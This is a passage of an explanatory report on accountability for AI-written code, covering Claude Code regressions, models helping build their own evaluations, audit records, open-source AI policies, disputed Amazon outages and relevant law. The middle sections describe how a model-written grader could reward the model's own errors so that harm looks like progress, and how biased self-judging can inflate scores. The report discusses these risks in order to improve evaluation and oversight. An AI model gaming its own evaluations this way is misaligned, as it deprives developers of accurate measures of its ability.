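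The lost reasoning was a real bug, and the most revealing of the six. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning so that the model can later see why it made each edit. To save money, a change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had started.

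According to Anthropic, this bug got past several human and automated code reviews, two kinds of tests, automated verification and use by staff. To catch it, a test would have had to leave a session idle for over an hour and then continue it for several turns. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

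Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 didn't find it. This is encouraging, but it is only one bug, and Anthropic already knew it was there. The post-mortem gives no false alarm rate. Opus 4.7 was also released three weeks after the bug, so the released model couldn't have reviewed the change beforehand.

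The last change was an instruction for Claude to use no more than 25 words between actions and, usually, no more than 100 in its final reply. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline in performance. After users complained, performance fell by 3% on one evaluation in a broader set.

A drop of that size is hard to detect. Suppose a model passes 70% of tasks before a change and 67% after it. If the team runs 500 tasks with each version, chance alone will typically shift the difference between the two scores by about 3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the team would need about 3,750 tasks for each version. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, but teams that change a prompt every few days may still not run enough.

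After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that customers use. Neither that promise nor its existing checks prevented the faults of 2026. It has since promised to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, test every change to the system prompt on each model, give its automated reviewer access to more repositories, and release risky changes gradually. These measures address the causes it found. Having staff use the public version matters most for the lost reasoning bug, because they can't find a bug that their own version doesn't have.

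In both years, users noticed the decline before Anthropic had identified any of the causes. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises the company for "silently" degrading Claude Code for seven weeks. The seven weeks start with the lower effort setting, which Anthropic had explained in a notice inside the product, so "silently" is too strong for that change. But LeadDev also reports that users assumed the problem was their own. People who assume this are less likely to report a fault, and Anthropic was depending on users' reports.

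### Models that measure themselves

Evaluations are the main way developers find out whether a model has improved. If the model helps build or repair them, its mistakes can affect the score.

Repairs to an evaluation harness can inflate a model's score even when every repair is correct. Suppose a model solves 700 of 1,000 tasks, and the harness misgrades 5% of all answers. It fails 35 correct answers and passes 15 wrong ones, so the score is 68% instead of 70%. The developer asks the model to investigate its failures, and the model correctly identifies the 35 that the harness misgraded. Correcting those raises the score to 71.5%, which is 1.5 points too high because nobody checked the passes for errors. If the model also wrongly attributes some of its real failures to the harness, the score will rise further.

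OpenAI doesn't say whether its staff investigated passes as well as failures when GPT-5.3-Codex helped diagnose its evaluations. The announcement does describe the model measuring its own usefulness. A researcher wanted to know how much work it did in each turn, so the model wrote simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, positive and negative replies from users, and signs of progress, and applied them to the records of test sessions. OpenAI concluded that users were happier and that the model understood their intentions better.

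People can read such rules and run them again, which makes them easier to check than another model's opinion. It is less clear that the rules count the right things. A model may ask few questions because it understands the request or because it is guessing. In the booking example, the agent asked no questions and the product manager would probably have thanked it, even though it had wrongly treated UTC as London time.

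The Claude model that judges Anthropic's Claude Code sessions has a similar weakness. A session counts as a success if neither the user nor the judge notices a mistake, and the judge may well miss the same mistakes as the agent.

Another of Anthropic's measurements, which includes a check on the judge, used 129 moments when its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction while working with Claude. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. The judge, another Claude that could see how the session had turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's actual decision. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. With so few cases, that increase is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

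To test whether the judge was biased, Anthropic repeated the exercise with 127 moments at which the researcher had made a good decision. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it doesn't always favor Claude. But nobody knows what an impartial judge would have chosen, and a mild preference for Claude could have raised both figures. To check for this, a few researchers who hadn't been involved could judge the same moments without knowing which suggestion came from a model.

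### How a mistake could hide itself

A faulty tool could cause a more serious problem if the developer used it for both training and testing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a case like this, so the following example is invented.

Suppose a model writes a program to grade coding tasks, and 20 of the 1,000 tasks involve London meetings in summer. The model usually overlooks the difference between UTC and London time, so its program has the wrong answers for those tasks. The program rewards solutions that make the same mistake and penalises correct ones. Before training, the model solves 8 of the 20 correctly, but the program gives it credit only for the other 12. After training with these rewards, the model gets all 20 wrong, and the program marks them all as correct.

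| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved correctly | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Passed by the grading program | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

One mistake raises the overall score by 0.8 percentage points and lowers the model's true ability by the same amount, so the harm looks like progress. If the new model writes the next grading program, it is even more likely to repeat the mistake. A person could still find the mistake by reading the answers, which wasn't possible with Thompson's compiler, but a rising score gives nobody a reason to read them.

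A developer can reasonably trust a tool that its model wrote if something independent of the model would reveal the tool's mistakes. One of the simplest independent checks is a physical measurement, such as a program's running time, which doesn't require a better programmer. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the program run about 52 times as fast on average, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. The measured speedup doesn't depend on Claude's opinion of its own work. Correctness checks still matter, because a program can also run faster by skipping part of its job.

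Developers can also check tools against answers fixed in advance. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude agents looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents reached 97%, while two human researchers who had about a week reached 23%. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so a sound score on one task can be a poor guide to performance on another, no matter who wrote the scoring rules.

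Developers can also test their evaluations by applying the idea of mutation testing to a model. They could damage the model on purpose, for instance by deleting its earlier reasoning, and check that its scores fall. Anthropic said after the 2025 faults that it had developed evaluations that better distinguished working versions of Claude from broken ones. This method can identify an insensitive evaluation before a real fault exposes it, but only for the types of fault that developers think to introduce.

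Wheeler's advice to use an older compiler suggests keeping an old evaluation harness too, preferably one that people wrote before the current models existed. If the old and new harnesses disagree about whether a model has improved, somebody should find out why. This will stop working once the old tasks become too easy or leak into training data.

When a judgment can't be checked against a timer or a known answer, people can grade a random sample themselves. If they checked 200 of the sessions that Claude had labeled successful and found that 20 had failed, the developer could estimate that about 10% of those labels were wrong, with a margin of roughly 4 percentage points either way. The sample has to include sessions that look fine, since nobody would otherwise examine them. Outside auditors could do the grading if the developer gave them access to the records, and they would have less reason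 to hope for a high score.

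## Who answers for AI-written code, and what can an auditor check?

An auditor usually arrives months after a change. By then the agent's session is over and the person who approved the code may have forgotten it, so what the auditor can check depends on what the team recorded at the time of the change.

### The records an audit needs

Suppose the room-booking company asks an auditor how the July fault got into its website. The auditor would want these records.

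| Record | What it might show |
|---|---|
| Who or what wrote each change | An agent wrote both the reminder code and its test |
| Model version, settings and tools | Which other code the same model wrote, and might have got wrong in the same way |
| Instructions and session log | The request did not mention time zones, and the agent never opened the file that explains how the database stores times |
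| Tests run and their results | The only test of the reminder ignored time zones |
| Reviews by people and models | A reviewer approved the change in two minutes without comment |
| The person who approved it | Somebody who had the authority to accept the change and can explain why |

The session log is the most informative of these and probably the easiest to lose, because it isn't part of the repository. Running the agent again can't replace a lost log, because the agent may write different code, and the model's developer may have retired the model by then.

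An auditor also can't tell from the model's name alone whether a known fault in the coding tool affected a piece of code. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in early 2026, for example, were to its settings, memory and instructions, not to the model.

### What labels and signatures prove

A commit label is a line of text that somebody adds to the message describing a change. Even the author's name comes from a setting that anyone can edit. Few people have a reason to credit an agent falsely, so a label that names one is decent evidence that the agent was involved, but a missing label is almost no evidence that an agent wasn't.

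Programmers can also sign a commit with a secret digital key. The signature proves that someone with access to the key signed that exact content. It doesn't prove that the key's owner wrote or read the code, and an agent working on the owner's computer may be able to use the key.

A signed build record connects the finished program to its source code. Under SLSA, an industry specification for such records, the build service signs a statement that names the source commit, the build process and the digital fingerprint of the resulting file. A user whose file has the same fingerprint knows which commit it came from, as long as nobody has tampered with the build service. This protects against somebody swapping the file after the build but not against mistakes in the source, so a release containing the July fault would still have a valid record. The record wouldn't reveal Thompson's back door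 either, because it would correctly name the clean source code and the compiler that secretly inserted the back door.

### Rules in open-source projects

Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so they have had to decide who answers for it. The Linux kernel holds the person who submits a change fully responsible. That person must review all AI-generated code and add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to contribute it. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the line, because only a human can legally certify that right. The kernel's rules on AI grew out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers and took effect with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

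Contributors should also disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag, which originally named the agent and the model version. In May 2026 Cody Zuschlag proposed the same practice for Xen, which runs several operating systems on one machine. His patch carried a tag crediting GPT-5.5, and Stabellini (2026) approved it in review.

By July some Linux kernel developers wanted to remove the model's name from the tags that disclose AI assistance. Christian Brauner argued that the name gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information, and he proposed "Assisted-by: LLM" instead. Corbet (2026) put this to other developers in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* because he was reluctant to set policy himself. He mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting patches. Another proposal, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*,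 would have abolished the tags. The shorter tag has since appeared in at least one developer's copy of the kernel's rules.

Brauner's argument is sound for reviewers, who have to judge the same code whichever model wrote it. But the change hurts auditors, because if a model turns out to make a particular mistake, they can't search the kernel's history for other code it wrote. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet, suggested recording which parts the model did, such as the design, code or tests. Auditors could then at least see when a model had written both the code and its tests, as in the reminder example.

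The kernel's rules also cover AI-generated bug reports. An assistant that finds a non-trivial bug should try to demonstrate it, write and test a fix, and state anything it couldn't do. A person must decide whether to send the report. Maintainers had been wasting time on reports that nobody had verified.

Some projects put more weight on whether contributors understand their code. In May 2026, contributors to Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, discussed a draft policy. One suggested wording in *doc: add an AI contribution policy* (2026) would expect contributors to understand every change and "be able to explain the changes in your own words". It would also forbid them to answer maintainers' questions by pasting an AI system's replies. Without that ban, the questions would mostly test the AI system. In 2025, the compiler project LLVM had a more permissive policy,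 quoted in *docs/code-provenance: clarify the scope of AI exceptions*, which held contributors responsible for AI-assisted code but only encouraged them to review it.

QEMU, which imitates one kind of computer on another, took the strictest position. From June 2025 its policy was to decline any contribution "believed to include or derive from AI generated content". The reasons were largely legal. It was unclear who held the copyright in a model's output, so contributors might not be able to certify that they had the right to submit it. *docs: define policy forbidding use of AI code generators* proposed starting with a strict rule and relaxing it later.

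In *docs/devel: relax policy on AI-generated contributions* (May 2026), Bonzini proposed loosening QEMU's ban. He argued that a complete ban had been easy to maintain when models rarely produced usable code, but that the tools had improved. His proposal would allow AI help with tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes, according to Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions*. Copyright disputes seem less likely over such changes, and reviewers can check them quickly.

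A ban on AI-written code can leave an auditor with worse records than a disclosure rule does, because anyone who breaks the ban has to hide the evidence. A disclosure rule has the same problem if maintainers treat labelled code as unwelcome. Developers of GHC, the main compiler for the Haskell language, argued about this in July 2026. Moritz (2026) asked whether a contributor who disclosed AI use, understood the code and met every other requirement would still face objections. If so, he wrote, the label did more than record where the code came from.

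### Did AI cause Amazon's outages?

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused an outage in the company's cloud division in December 2025. The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*). Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times had reported at least two such outages, and Amazon called the claim of a second one "entirely false".

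Both explanations of the December outage could be true. An engineer may have given Kiro too much access, and Kiro may then have made the damaging change. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage, but that doesn't show that a person would have. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the outage as an AI incident in *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026). The listing adds little evidence because an AI system wrote its description of events.

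A second dispute began in March, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting the document was written for, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

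Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own account. The denial covers a single week, while the deleted line concerned incidents over several months, so Amazon could be right about that week even if AI-assisted changes had contributed to earlier outages.

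Counting the outages linked to AI would not settle the matter. If 60% of Amazon's changes were AI-assisted and 60% of its outages followed such a change, AI-assisted changes would be no riskier than others. If only 20% of changes were AI-assisted, the same outages would make them six times as risky per change:

(60 ÷ 20) ÷ (40 ÷ 80) = 6

An auditor therefore needs labels on all changes, including the ones that caused no trouble. Amazon has said it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it gave The Register no data that would let outsiders check this, according to an extract in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*.

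Accounts of the rules Amazon introduced after the outages also conflict. Amazon confirms that it made peer review mandatory for production access after the December outage. According to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the shopping site's infrastructure, wrote in March that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats this, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it requires no such sign-off.

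NDTV, citing Business Insider, also describes a 90-day "code safety reset", in which temporary rules would add "controlled friction" to changes to the most important parts of the shopping site. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. The denial doesn't rule out stricter rules for all changes, which might work better. A rule for AI-assisted changes alone gives a junior engineer in a hurry a reason not to mention using AI.

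### Tools that write or check safety-critical code

Aircraft and car makers have long had to decide how far to trust software that writes or checks other software. Under both industries' standards, a tool gets more scrutiny if its errors could reach the product undetected.

DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, requires a company to qualify a tool if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means showing, with documents and tests, that it can be trusted for a particular use. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the requirements for five levels of qualification. At level 1, the strictest, the tool's developers have to work with much the same rigour as the developers of the flight software.

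| Worst effect of a fault in the flight software | Tool that writes code | Checking tool that also lets the company cut other steps | Other checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Hazardous | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Major | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5 |
| Minor | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5 |

Tools that write code face stricter rules because they can add a fault, whereas a checking tool can only miss one.

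Under ISO 26262, which applies to cars, a company first determines whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. If it could, the company estimates how likely it is to prevent or catch the tool's mistakes. If the company is highly confident that it would, the tool needs no qualification.

Under either standard, a company could use an unqualified coding agent as long as other steps fully verified the code. The company would save time only on writing the code. If it used a model in place of human reviewers, it would have to justify trusting that model as well. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the best reviewer's top five findings missed more than a quarter of the known bugs. That makes high confidence hard to justify, especially if the coding agent and the reviewer make correlated errors.

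Qualifying the agent itself looks much harder. DO-330 calls for requirements that state what the tool should do, so that testers can check its behaviour against them. Such requirements can be written for a tool that turns diagrams into code by fixed rules, but nobody has a precise statement of what a coding agent should produce for every possible request.

The evidence would also go out of date quickly. ISO 26262 allows a company to cite a tool's past record, but only for the same version of the tool, and DO-330 requires an analysis of what each change to a qualified tool might affect. For a model, that analysis is close to guesswork. Claude Opus 4.7 found a bug in Claude Code that Opus 4.6 had missed, and nobody could have predicted that by comparing the two models' weights. A new version might just as easily lose an ability. If qualification took six months and a new model came out every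 three, the qualified agent would always be at least two releases behind.

A company could freeze a model whose weights it can download, along with the model's settings and instructions, but it has less control over a model that runs on its developer's servers. It is more practical to qualify the compilers, test tools and proof checkers that examine the agent's output than to qualify the agent itself, since those tools change less often than models do.

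### What the law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, puts responsibility on the manufacturer, the company that markets a product under its own name. The manufacturer's duties are the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. The regulation covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, the regulation as adopted has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

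From then on, manufacturers must assess a product's security risks, release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test its security regularly and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They must check outside components with due care, list the main ones, and keep technical documents, including test reports, for at least ten years. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

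An auditor would find those documents useful, but the regulation doesn't require a record of which lines a model wrote or who read them. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, and only more sensitive products, such as firewalls, always need an outside assessor.

The regulation also covers only security problems. It could apply to a phone app that exposed customers' email addresses, but not to a reminder that arrives two hours early. It probably covers a coding agent that customers install, such as Claude Code. It does not cover a grading program that an AI developer uses only internally, because the developer never puts it on the market.

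The US law that comes closest to covering those internal tools is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins describe the act as the first US law to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers. Similar laws in California and New York require published safety frameworks and incident reports but no such audits.

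The audits begin on 1 January 2028, later than the Act itself. They apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The company must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but can require the auditor to read it on the premises. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

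The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which does not mention source code or internal software. The section does require the framework to address the internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Having a model write the company's own tools is plainly internal use. But the framework has to cover only catastrophic risks, so it can leave out ordinary bugs in those tools. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or loss of control.

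An evaluation harness could be an exception, because the framework must explain how the company assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If a model wrote the scoring software, an auditor could reasonably ask how the company knows the scores are right, and request the tests and review records. The Act provides grounds for these questions, but it doesn't set a standard for judging the answers.

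A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Because the company writes the framework, it has a good deal of influence over what the auditor can hold it to. For example, the auditor can check the approvals if the company promises that a person will review every change to its evaluation software, but has much less to check if the company promises only "appropriate quality controls".
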